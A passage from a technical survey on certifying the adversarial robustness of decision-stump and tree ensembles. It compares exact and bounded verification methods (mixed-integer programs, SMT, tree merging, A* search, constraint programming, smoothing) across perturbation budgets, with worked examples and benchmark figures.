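The score is g₁(x1) + g₂(x2), and in general it is a sum of one such function per feature. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst case splits up in the same way:

min F(x′) = min Σ gⱼ(x′ⱼ) = Σ min gⱼ(x′ⱼ)

On the right, each minimum is over the values of x′ⱼ within ε of xⱼ. By the same argument as for trees, the right-hand side cannot exceed the left. The two are equal because the attacker can combine the worst value of every feature into one altered input. That input is within the budget, since ℓ∞ limits each feature separately. At a budget of 1.5, the minimum of g₁ is 0 and the minimum of g₂ is 1, which gives the correct total of 1.

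Each one-dimensional problem takes a single sweep. The program sorts the thresholds between xⱼ − ε and xⱼ + ε, starts at the lower end, adds the jump in score at each threshold, and records the lowest value. For x1, the sweep starts at 2.5, where the value is 0. The value rises to 3 after the threshold at 3 and returns to 0 after the threshold at 5. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time for T stumps is O(T log T), which grows slightly faster than the number of stumps.

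The same sweep gives the exact radius. The minimum can change only when the budget becomes large enough to cross another threshold. In the example, the thresholds are at distances of 1, 1 and 4 from the input. The minimum is 1 for a budget just above 1 and −1 for a budget just above 4, so the radius is 4. Andriushchenko and Hein check these distances in ascending order until the class flips.

The derivation requires only that each feature has its own limit, and the limits may differ. An analyst could allow a change of two years in age, 500 dollars in income and no change to a credit bureau's record, and the answer would still be exact. The analyst therefore does not have to choose one ℓ∞ budget for columns with different units.

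### Subtracting the largest losses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, solve the ℓ0 case exactly for stumps. For each feature, they compute the largest loss of score that changing it can cause:

lossⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − min gⱼ

Here the minimum is over all values of the feature. In the example, x1 currently contributes 3 and could contribute as little as 0, so its loss is 3. The loss for x2 is 1 − (−1) = 2.

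Changing one feature does not affect what another contributes, and every change uses one unit of the budget. The best attack with k changes therefore takes the k largest losses. Subtracting 3 from the score of 4 leaves 1, so one change cannot flip the class. Subtracting 2 more leaves −1, so two changes can, and the ℓ0 radius is 1. With d features, the computation takes O(T + d log d) time, where the second term is for sorting the losses.

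Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, reach the same method while studying how to explain a prediction by finding the fewest features whose change would alter it. They prove that ranking features by their effect on the score gives the right answer for any sum of one-feature functions, provided that each feature takes its values from a fixed list. For tree models, this requires each tree to use only one feature, though it may split on that feature several times.

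Wang and colleagues used this method to test stump ensembles trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. On a breast-cancer table with ten features, scaled from 0 to 1, certified accuracy was 89.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 but 4.4% when one feature could take any value. On a diabetes table with eight features, it fell from 64.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 to zero under the same one-feature change. Because the method is exact, these low figures are due to the models, not a loose bound. An ensemble that distinguished handwritten 1s from 5s kept a certified accuracy of 95.5% after one changed pixel and could withstand 3.3 changed pixels on average.

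Subtraction does not work for deeper trees, where the loss from changing one feature depends on the values of the others. A budget of one changed feature is still easy to check. To find features that cannot alter a prediction on their own, Chen and colleagues propose letting one feature vary while holding the rest fixed. The ensemble's output is then a step function of that feature, so it is enough to test one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds and one beyond each end. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 700 splits, so at most 700 altered rows cover every change to any one feature. Checking changes to two features could require about 245,000 rows, and three about 57 million, so larger budgets need a more selective search.

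### Why an ℓ2 budget is harder

Wang and colleagues collect the known results on how hard exact verification is and add their own:

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1, ℓ2 and other finite p above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Ensemble of stumps | O(T + d log d) | O(T log T) | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

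The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. For an NP-complete problem, no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Stumps become hard under ℓ1 and ℓ2 because moving one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. With an ℓ2 budget of 4.1 in the running example, the attacker could move x1 far enough to cause its loss of 3, or x2 far enough to cause its loss of 2, but not both. The squared changes needed are 1 and slightly more than 16, which together exceed the squared budget of 16.81. The true minimum is therefore 4 − 3 = 1, whereas treating the features separately would give 4 − 3 − 2 = −1.

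Hossain and colleagues prove that separate limits on each feature cannot reproduce a budget on the sum of the costs, because any such limits either allow some combinations of changes that exceed the budget or exclude some that are within it. An ℓ2 budget is one example, where the cost of each change is its square.

An ℓ0 budget is also shared, but every change uses the same amount of it. When changes use different amounts, the attacker faces the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some set of items can reach a target value D without exceeding a weight limit C. To prove that stump verification is NP-complete, Wang and colleagues turn each item into a stump with its own feature. For ℓ2, the stump's threshold lies at a distance of √w from the feature's current value, where w is the item's weight, and crossing it lowers the score by the item's value. The ℓ2 budget is √C and the score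 starts at about D. An attack succeeds only if the thresholds it crosses correspond to a set of items that solves the knapsack problem. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. Calzavara and colleagues give a similar proof based on choosing whole numbers that add up to a given total. In both proofs, no two stumps share a feature, so grouping stumps by feature cannot help.

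#### Bounding the answer with a table

Knapsack problems with small whole-number weights are often manageable with dynamic programming, which fills in a table of the best result for every amount of budget. Wang and colleagues adapt this technique by dividing the budget into small steps and rounding so that any error favours the attacker.

Let D(a, j) be the lowest total that the first j features can produce when the attacker has a steps to spend, and let C(b, j) be the lowest value of gⱼ within reach of b steps. For ℓ2, a step is an amount of squared distance. The program adds one feature at a time:

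D(a, j + 1) = min over b = 1, …, a of [ D(a − b + 1, j) + C(b, j + 1) ]

The "+ 1" keeps the bound sound. If an attack uses 2.3 steps on a feature, the program allows that feature 3 steps but counts only 2 toward the total limit, so the table covers every attack within the limit.

The step size determines how much this extra budget matters. In the example with an ℓ2 budget of 4.1, steps of 1 round the squared budget up from 16.81 to 17. x1 uses one step, but the extra step brings the budget left for x2 back to 17, which is enough to cross its threshold. The bound is therefore −1 and the result is "unknown". With steps of 0.01, x2 has only 15.82 left and cannot cross, so the bound is 1 and the input is certified.

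In practice, using fine steps lowers certified accuracy very little. Wang and colleagues compared the ℓ1 version with an exact solver on five datasets, using ensembles of 20 stumps. The dynamic program's certified accuracy was identical on two datasets and at most 0.1 percentage points lower on the other three, and it ran 40 to 120 times faster.

The bound is also fast enough to use in training. Training with it raised certified accuracy on images of sandals and sneakers from 12.5% to 67.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 0.5. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) later reached 83% to 84% on the same task by smoothing the stumps.

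### How much the per-tree bound gives away

For deeper trees, the sum of worst leaves remains the fastest certificate. Andriushchenko and Hein also ran an exact solver to measure what this bound misses. The table gives certified accuracy for trees of depth 4, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. The robust ensembles were trained to do well on this bound.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary trees, exact | Ordinary trees, bound | Robust trees, exact | Robust trees, bound |
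|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 19.0% | 18.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 44.8% | 38.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 58.4% | 52.9% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 10.4% | 0% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Speed-limit signs, 0.031 | 68.6% | 67.4% | 79.1% | 78.6% |

On the robust ensembles, the bound certifies at most half a percentage point fewer examples than the exact solver. Small ensemble size doesn't explain this, since four of the five have between 36 and 148 trees. The columns for ordinary trees are more relevant to someone certifying an existing model, and there the gap ranges from under 1 point to more than 10. On the digits, the bound certified none of the 10.4% of images that the exact solver certified.

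The gap also grows with depth. On the RNA data, it was 2.2 points for ordinary trees of depth 2, 5.5 for depth 4 and 12.3 for depth 8, even though the deeper ensembles had fewer trees. For ordinary stumps, ignoring shared features left a gap of about 2 points or less on the three medical and biological tables and none on the five image tasks, probably because an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so two stumps seldom use the same one.

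All these figures are for ℓ∞, which suits the bound best. Under an ℓ0 budget, the calculation allows every tree the full budget, as though the attacker could change a different feature in each one. In the running example with one changed feature, the bound is −1 − 2 − 1 = −4, while the true minimum is 1. An ensemble of a hundred trees that use different features would have the same problem, even with no conflicts over thresholds.

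The main advantage of the bound is its speed. For the robust RNA model, it checked 271,617 test rows in 3.5 seconds, about 0.013 milliseconds per row, while the exact solver took 32 minutes. A fraud scorer with a 2-millisecond limit could therefore try to certify each prediction as it makes it. For a larger model that recognised all ten handwritten digits, the bound certified 84.2% of 10,000 test images in 4.6 seconds. The exact solver raised this to 87.5% but took five and a half days. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found clear signs that exact verification time grows exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees, so a quick first pass becomes more useful as models grow.

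Running an attack can further reduce the number of rows that need an exact search. On the RNA data, the bound certified 52.9% of the rows for the ordinary depth-4 ensemble, and the model misclassified another 3.4%. A simple attack based on random search flipped the prediction on 34.2%, which left 9.5% for an exact search.

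## Searching for an exact answer on full tree ensembles

Rows that neither a fast bound nor a quick attack can settle need an exact search. An altered row reaches one leaf in each tree and lies in the boxes of all those leaves, so an attack means choosing one leaf per tree so that all the chosen boxes overlap. An exact method finds the lowest total score among the choices within the budget, or the nearest choice that flips the class.

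The three stumps in the running example have two leaves each, which makes eight combinations:

| Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Total | Inputs that reach these leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 < x1 ≤ 5, x2 ≤ 6 |
| +2 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 3 < x1 ≤ 5, x2 > 6 |
| +2 | −2 | +1 | 1 | x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 6 |
| +2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | x1 ≤ 3, x2 > 6 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 6 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | x1 > 5, x2 > 6 |
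| −1 | −2 | +1 | −2 | none |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −4 | none |

Only six combinations of leaves are possible, because the worst leaves of trees A and B need conflicting values of x1. The worst-leaf sum of −2 for an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5 comes from one of the impossible combinations. Excluding that combination leaves the true minimum of 1.

With stumps, grouping the trees by feature removes all such conflicts. In a deeper tree, each leaf box limits several features, and choosing a leaf in one tree can rule out leaves in others through any of those features. Suppose one tree's worst leaf requires x1 ≤ 10 and x2 ≤ 5, while another's requires x2 > 5 and x3 ≤ 1. The best value of x2 for the attacker depends on how x1 and x3 affect the remaining trees, so an algorithm cannot choose the feature values one at a time.

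### From one tree to many

A single tree has no conflicts between leaves, so the exact answer is the shortest distance from the row to any leaf box with a different class. Chen and colleagues compute this in one pass by updating the distance at each test on the way down, so the time is proportional to the number of nodes. Under ℓ0, the distance to a box is the number of features that lie outside its intervals.

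For ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into trees. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "a or not b or c". Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false, which in the example is the path where a is false, b is true and c is false. If there are m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path scores −m and every other leaf scores +1.

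An assignment that satisfies every clause gives a total of m. If any clause is false, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The difficulty comes from choosing one leaf in each tree so that a single input reaches them all, and it remains even when the attacker may change every feature by any amount.

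Ensembles trained on real data need not be as hard to verify as ones built from logic puzzles. Chen and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on the number of features as well as the number of trees. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes time of order nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, but with two features the second expression is only 1,600², or 2.56 million. With 30 features it is 1,600³⁰, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

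### Writing the attack as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for the nearest attack as a mixed-integer linear program and give it to a general-purpose solver. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers.

The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each distinct test in the ensemble, equal to 1 if the altered row passes the test. It also has a variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the row reaches that leaf. The example tree from Calzavara and colleagues tests x1 ≤ 10 at the root, then x2 ≤ 5 on the left or x2 ≤ 8 on the right. With p, a and b for these tests and l₁ to l₄ for the leaves from left to right, the constraints are:

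l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

l₁ + l₂ = p = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)

l₁ ≤ a ≤ 1 − l₂

l₃ ≤ b ≤ 1 − l₄

a ≤ b

The first line selects exactly one leaf. The next three make the tests consistent with that leaf, so if l₁ is 1, both p and a must be 1. The last line holds because any value at or below 5 is also at or below 8. Constraints like this link the trees, since tests on the same feature can appear in different trees. They rule out the impossible pair in the running example.

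One more constraint requires the leaf scores to add up to the other class. What remains is the distance to minimise. For ℓ0, a feature counts as unchanged if it stays between the same two neighbouring thresholds, because the attacker could then have left it alone. Its cost is 1 − p(above) + p(below), where p(above) is the test at the nearest threshold at or above the current value and p(below) is the test at the nearest one below it. In the running example, let p₃ and p₅ be the tests x1 ≤ 3 and x1 ≤ 5, and let q be x2 ≤ 6. Since each tree is a stump, the leaf variables drop out, and the whole program is:

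minimise (1 − p₅ + p₃) + (1 − q)

subject to p₃ ≤ p₅ and −1 + 3p₅ − 3p₃ + 2q ≤ 0

The second constraint requires the ensemble's score to be zero or lower. The optimal solution changes both features and has an objective value of 2, which is consistent with the ℓ0 radius of 1.

The formulation can also handle categorical features that a pipeline has split into yes/no columns. An extra constraint requires exactly one of a feature's columns to be 1. Switching category then changes two columns, so giving each a weight of one half makes the switch count as one changed feature. This works as long as the program has a variable for every one of the feature's columns.

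#### How the solver gets to an answer

A solver usually begins by allowing fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the program easy to solve. It then picks a test with a fractional value, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and repeats on each branch. Each fractional solution gives a lower bound on the size of any real attack in its branch, so the solver can discard branches that cannot beat the best attack so far. In the running example, the smallest fractional solution changes x1 completely and x2 by half, for a total of 1.5 changed features. The real total must be a whole number, so this already proves that an attack must change at least two features.

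The fractional bound is much weaker on larger models. For a 300-tree model of particle-collision data, Chen and colleagues found that the bound certified an average ℓ∞ radius only one-eighth of the true average. Computing the bound took 50 minutes per row, compared with 68 minutes for the exact answer.

Kantchelian and colleagues found the nearest attacks on a model of 1,000 trees of depth 4 that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. They also trained a model of 1,000 trees of depth 6 on altered images to make it more robust. On that model the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so they used the best attack it could find in an hour. An attack from an unfinished run does not certify robustness, but the solver's lower bound from that run can.

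An analyst who needs an answer for only one perturbation budget can constrain the attack's distance to that budget and check whether any such attack exists. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* notes that this may be much easier than finding the nearest attack.

### Writing the attack as a logical formula

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced VeriGB, a tool that expresses the same question as a logical formula. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a formula that mixes logical statements with arithmetic.

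A leaf becomes the statement that every test on its path has the right outcome and that the tree's score equals the leaf's score. A tree is a list of such statements joined by "or". VeriGB joins the trees by "and", then adds the budget and the condition that the class changes. For the running example with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5, all of these lines must hold together:

(x1 ≤ 5 and A = 2) or (x1 > 5 and A = −1)

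(x1 ≤ 3 and B = −2) or (x1 > 3 and B = 1)

(x2 ≤ 6 and C = 1) or (x2 > 6 and C = −1)

2.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 5.5 and 0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 3.5

A + B + C ≤ 0

The limits on x2 force C to be 1, so A + B must be −1 or lower. Only the two low leaves together give a sum that low, and reaching both would require x1 to be above 5 and also at or below 3. The formula therefore has no solution, which certifies that no attack exists within the limits. If it had a solution, the solver would return values of x1 and x2 that are a working attack.

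VeriGB speeds up the search by deleting leaves that the budget puts out of reach, such as C's second leaf here. With several classes, it checks each possible wrong class in a separate thread and stops as soon as one thread finds an attack. Einziger and colleagues gave it ten minutes per image on models that recognised all ten digits. When each pixel could change by one brightness level out of 255, these shares of the images ran out of time:

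| Depth | 20 trees | 50 trees | 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 8.5% | 60% |

Size alone does not predict these failures. On photographs of traffic signs, only 1% of checks timed out, even for large models. On house-price models, the attacker could change six floor-area measurements by 160 square feet each. No checks timed out on those models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% did with 500.

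Timeouts can also distort a comparison between budgets. For the digit model with 50 trees of depth 10, VeriGB verified 39.6% of images against changes of three brightness levels but 46% against changes of five. The true share of robust images cannot rise with the budget, because a certificate for five levels also covers three. Enough checks timed out to account for the difference, and an evaluator could resolve some of them by counting images certified at a larger budget as certified at the smaller one.

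SMT solvers are still used. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses the solver Z3 to check whether models of earthquake ground movement obey physical rules. It notes that Z3 always terminates on this kind of formula, but nothing limits how long that takes. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, consider the approach elegant but usually slower than mixed-integer programming, and often much slower.

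### Merging trees and stopping early

Chen and colleagues exploit a property of boxes that general-purpose solvers do not use directly. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common region. Along any one feature, each box is an interval. If every two intervals overlap, the highest lower end is below every upper end, so the values just above that lower end lie in every interval. This holds for each feature, and combining the shared values across features gives a region common to all the boxes. Not all shapes have this property; for example, the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs but have no point in common.

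Checking leaves two at a time is therefore enough. The method draws a graph with a point for each leaf within the budget and a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap. A possible combination is then a clique, a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line, with one point from each tree. In the running example, with no budget limit, lines join 11 of the 12 pairs of leaves from different trees, all except the low leaves of A and B.

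Listing all the cliques would take too long on a large ensemble, so the method merges the trees in small groups. To merge A and B, it lists their overlapping pairs of leaves and treats each pair as one leaf of a new tree. For these two stumps, the new tree is the same function of x1 that grouping by feature gave, with scores of 0, 3 and 0. It has no leaf for the impossible pair, so the sum of worst leaves is now exact.

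In a larger ensemble, the program keeps merging the merged trees, level by level, until one tree is left. Its leaves are all the possible combinations, so the answer is exact. The program can also stop at any level and add up the worst leaf of each merged tree. This sum is sound because merging discards only impossible combinations, so it still covers every real attack. Stopping before the first merge gives the ordinary sum of worst leaves.

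Most of the benefit comes from the first few levels. The table compares the early-stopped bound with the mixed-integer program on ordinary boosted trees, under ℓ∞ and with features scaled from 0 to 1. The radii and times are averages per row:

| Data | Trees and depth | Exact radius | Radius from merging | Exact time | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, depth 6 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
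| Diabetes | 20, depth 5 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| Forest cover | 80, depth 8 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| Web spam | 100, depth 8 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Particle collisions | 300, depth 8 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000, depth 4 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |

Merging recovers between two-thirds and nearly all of the exact radius. The comparison is less precise for forest cover and particle collisions, where the slow exact solver ran on 50 rows and merging ran on 500. The solver took far less time on the 1,000 shallow trees than on the 300 deep ones, so the number of trees is a poor predictor of whether an exact search will finish.

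#### Why an ℓ0 budget needs extra work

The method assumes that the set of allowed inputs is itself a box. This is true for an ℓ∞ budget or a separate range for each feature, but not for an ℓ0 budget. With one change allowed in the running example, A's low leaf and C's low leaf are each reachable and their boxes overlap, but reaching both at once takes two changes.

One remedy is to run the method once for every set of k features, leaving those k free for the attacker to change and fixing the rest. Each run then covers a box. On a table with 128 features, this takes 128 runs for one change, 8,128 for two and 341,376 for three. Because each run has only k free features, the (2Kn)ᵈ in the bound on running time becomes (2Kn)ᵏ. Exact ℓ0 verification therefore takes polynomial time for a small fixed k and becomes hard only as k grows.

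A program could instead record how many features each merged leaf requires the attacker to change, and discard leaves that exceed k. This needs only one run, but stopping early helps less. In the running example with k = 1, merging A and B gives a worst score of 0, and C alone can still reach −1, so the bound is −1 until the final merge discards the combinations that need two changes.

### Searching the most promising leaves first

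Much of the computation in merging goes to combinations of leaves that cannot affect the answer. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool that builds combinations one leaf at a time and always extends the most promising one.

Veritas uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. For each partial combination of leaves, it adds the scores of the leaves already chosen to an estimate for the remaining trees. The estimate uses the leaf in each remaining tree that is most favorable to the attacker and still overlaps the chosen leaves. Because this estimate never underestimates what the attacker could achieve, the first complete combination to reach the front of the queue is the true worst case.

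For the running example with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5, the search goes as follows:

1. With no leaves chosen, the estimate is −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, the same as the sum of worst leaves.
2. If A takes its low leaf, x1 is above 5 and B can only score +1. The estimate becomes −1 + 1 + 1 = 1.
3. If A takes its high leaf, B can still score −2. The estimate becomes 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

Every possible attack falls under step 2 or step 3, so no attack can bring the score below 1. Veritas has therefore certified the row after a single choice, before building a full combination. At any point in a search, the lowest estimate in the queue is a sound lower bound on the score, and the row is proven safe once that bound rises above zero.

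To find attacks quickly, Veritas can also give the estimate less weight, which favours combinations with more trees settled. A complete combination with a negative score is a working attack, even if another combination scores lower. Merging yields an attack only if it finishes.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging method on a 50-tree digit model, in 1,260 searches for a certified ℓ∞ radius, allowing ten seconds for each bound. Veritas certified a larger radius in 15.5% of the searches and the same radius in the others. It could prove its answer optimal in 99% of them. In 59% of the bound calculations, it matched the merging method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster.

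They then set harder tasks, with ensembles of 25 to 500 trees, random limits on the features and 30 seconds per task. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging did. It still ended many tasks with a gap between its bounds, and the gap grew with the number and depth of the trees. Its queue of partial combinations can also fill the available memory, which they limited to four gigabytes.

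Veritas accepts other constraints if a partial combination of leaves that breaks the constraint still breaks it after more leaves are added. An ℓ0 budget qualifies, because adding leaves never reduces the number of features that must change. Devos and colleagues used a similar constraint on a model with 100 trees of depth 10 that predicts how many views a video will get from the words in its title and description, to find which k extra words would raise the prediction most. For the words "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised it by almost five orders of magnitude. Their robustness experiments used ℓ∞, so they do not measure how fast Veritas would certify robustness under an ℓ0 budget.

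#### Several classes and a chosen target

With more than two classes, most tools compare the predicted class with one other class at a time. This is exact for an ordinary certificate, because the prediction changes only if some other class outscores the predicted one.

The shortcut can fail when the attacker wants one particular class, such as the top credit grade, because that class must outscore all the others on the same altered row. In an example from Devos and colleagues, classes 0, 1 and 2 score 15, 6 and 18 on one input and 16, 20 and 8 on another. Class 0 beats class 1 on the first input and class 2 on the second. But it can beat class 1 only when height is below 200 and class 2 only when height is 200 or more, so it can never beat both on the same input.

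Their extension of Veritas tracks the scores of all classes in one search. On boosted trees for six benchmark datasets, pairwise checks left 7% to 30% of targeted attacks unresolved. A pairwise certificate is always valid, because a class that cannot outscore one particular rival cannot win, although the paper's introduction calls these results incorrect. The pairwise method can, however, fail to certify safe cases. On a letter-recognition task, 16% of the cases were safe but the method could not prove it. The full search took under a second on average, but the models had only 5 to 20 trees per class, to avoid timeouts.

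### Constraint programming

The newest exact solvers come from research on counterfactual explanations, which show a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. For a two-class model, finding that change is the same calculation as finding the nearest attack. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) introduced CPCF, which uses constraint programming. A constraint solver tracks the values each variable can still take and deletes those that conflict with its choices so far.

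CPCF gives each numerical feature one variable, the number of the interval it falls in. In the running example, x1 has intervals 0, 1 and 2, separated by the thresholds 3 and 5. Choosing A's low leaf forces the variable to 2, which immediately rules out B's low leaf. CPCF looks up each feature's contribution to the distance in a table with one entry per interval. For ℓ0, the entries for x1 are 1, 0 and 1, and switching to ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes only the table entries.

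Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF with OCEAN, a more recent mixed-integer program, on ten tables. The models had 100 trees of depth 5, and each search could use eight threads for up to 15 minutes. Both solvers found provably nearest changes in over 99% of searches, including those on XGBoost models. On random forests, CPCF's median time under ℓ1 ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the tables, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. CPCF was also faster on every table under ℓ0 and ℓ2.

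Much of the difference came from setting up the problem, after which the two solvers took similar times. An operator who certifies thousands of rows against one model could build the mixed-integer program once and change only its objective for each row. Khouna and colleagues find OCEAN competitive in that situation when features have a moderate number of thresholds.

They also tested a solver for maximum satisfiability, which satisfies as many weighted logical statements as possible. It was fastest on forests where each tree casts one whole vote, but it was inefficient on boosted trees, whose numerical scores need a much larger logical encoding. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) divides the methods the same way.

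Two settings need care when an explanation tool is used to produce certificates. CPCF requires the new class to win by a small margin, so it could miss an attack that wins by less. It can also use an isolation forest, a model that flags outliers, to restrict the search to plausible rows. Without that restriction, 18% to 96% of the nearest changes passed the filter, depending on the table. A certificate from a restricted search covers only attacks that pass the filter, so it is valid in use only if the operator runs the same filter on incoming rows and rejects those it flags.

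Other work from 2026, such as *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues), concerns pairs of inputs anywhere in the data space and does not certify individual rows.

### Which tools can handle an ℓ0 budget

| Method | ℓ0 budget | Other budgets | Result if it stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program (Kantchelian and colleagues) | built in, with optional weights | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | best attack so far and a sound bound |
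| CPCF | built in, with optional weights | ℓ1, ℓ2 | best attack so far and a sound bound |
| Veritas | through an added constraint | ℓ∞ and other box-shaped budgets | sound bound, often with an attack |
| Merging | one run per set of k features | ℓ∞ and other box-shaped budgets | sound bound |
| VeriGB | not in the published encoding | ℓ∞, and in principle ℓ1 | "unknown" |

VeriGB's formula could also express an ℓ0 budget by including, for each feature, a statement that the feature has changed, and limiting how many of these statements may be true. Silva, a tool that Ranzato and Zanella (2020) present in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, also works with boxes and can give complete answers for standard attacks. However, according to Devos and colleagues, Ranzato and Zanella tested only the smallest ℓ∞ budget.

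For a budget of one feature, the analyst needs none of these tools, because trying one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is exact. For larger budgets, the mixed-integer program and CPCF have the advantage that one completed run gives the radius, and so the answer for every budget. At CPCF's median times for random forests under ℓ1, 10,000 rows would take roughly 4 to 32 hours on eight threads. Khouna and colleagues report ℓ0 times only for random forests, and Kantchelian and colleagues give ℓ0 distances for boosted trees but no solving times. An analyst should therefore time a sample of rows before committing to a full test set.

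## Smoothing tree models exactly, and certifying mixed feature types

An exact search may run out of time on a large ensemble. Randomized smoothing always finishes, and for some tree models it doesn't require sampling. The route a noisy copy of the input takes through a tree depends only on which tests it passes, so a program can calculate the probabilities of passing those tests and combine them into the exact vote share.

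### One tree with yes/no features

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, showed how to do this for a single tree whose features are all 0 or 1. The noise keeps each feature's value with probability α and flips it with probability 1 − α. For each node, let s be the share of positive predictions among the noisy copies that reach it. At a leaf, s is the leaf's own output. At every other node,

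s = P(left) × s(left child) + P(right) × s(right child)

The branch that the original row would take has probability α, and the other has probability 1 − α. The program works up from the leaves, and the value at the root is the exact vote share.

A similar recursion finds the worst ℓ0 attack. For each node and each number of changes r, the program stores the lowest share the attacker can cause there. If the attacker leaves the node's feature alone, they can split the r changes between the two subtrees in any way, since the noise sends some copies down each. If the attacker changes the node's feature, the probabilities of going left and right swap, and r − 1 changes remain. The program tries every option and keeps the lowest result.

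The attack recursion requires each feature to appear at most once in the whole tree. If a feature appeared in both subtrees, one change to it would alter both, but the program would count two changes and could miss an attack. Computing the vote share alone doesn't need this condition, since each copy follows a single path.

Suppose a tree has three levels of tests and seven features, and the last test on each path decides the class. The row passes every test and α is 0.7, so the positive share is 0.7. The attacker's best single change is to the last test on the row's path, which 49% of the copies reach. The share becomes 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.51 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the vote stays positive. A certificate that used only the share would have to allow for a model that reads just one feature, where one change would lower the share to 0.3.

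Lee and colleagues tested the method on Bace, a set of 1,513 molecules described by 1,024 yes/no features, each recording whether some chemical substructure is present. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, while an attacker altered some test molecules. With an ordinary tree, changing one feature could always move a positive molecule's score to 0 or a negative one's to 1. The smoothed tree was more robust at every attack budget they tried.

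They also compared the exact worst-case share with the one from their general certificate, which is valid for any model. The two differed by 0.358 on average after one change and by 0.402 after two. These gaps are large, given that the vote flips at 0.5. However, the experiment covers one tree, not an ensemble.

### The exact score distribution of a stump ensemble

An ensemble adds up many scores, so the vote share depends on the distribution of their total. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, by Horváth, Müller and colleagues, presents DRS, a method that computes this distribution exactly when every tree is a stump.

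DRS first groups the stumps by feature, as the exact ℓ∞ method does, so each group's score depends on one noisy feature. Gaussian smoothing draws the noise for each feature independently, so the group scores are independent too. The probability that a group has a given score is the probability that its noisy feature lands in the corresponding range.

In the running example, let σ = 2. The input x1 = 4 is half a standard deviation from each of its thresholds, 3 and 5, so the noisy value stays between them with probability 0.383. The input x2 = 2 is two standard deviations below its threshold of 6, and the noisy value passes it with probability 0.023. Multiplying the probabilities gives the distribution of the total:

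| | x2 group scores +1 (0.977) | x2 group scores −1 (0.023) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 group scores 3 (0.383) | total 4, probability 0.374 | total 2, probability 0.009 |
| x1 group scores 0 (0.617) | total 1, probability 0.603 | total −1, probability 0.014 |

Only the last total is negative, so the positive share is 0.986. The smoothing theorem then gives the smoothed model an ℓ2 radius of 2 × Φ⁻¹(0.986), or about 4.39. The original ensemble's radius is still 4.12.

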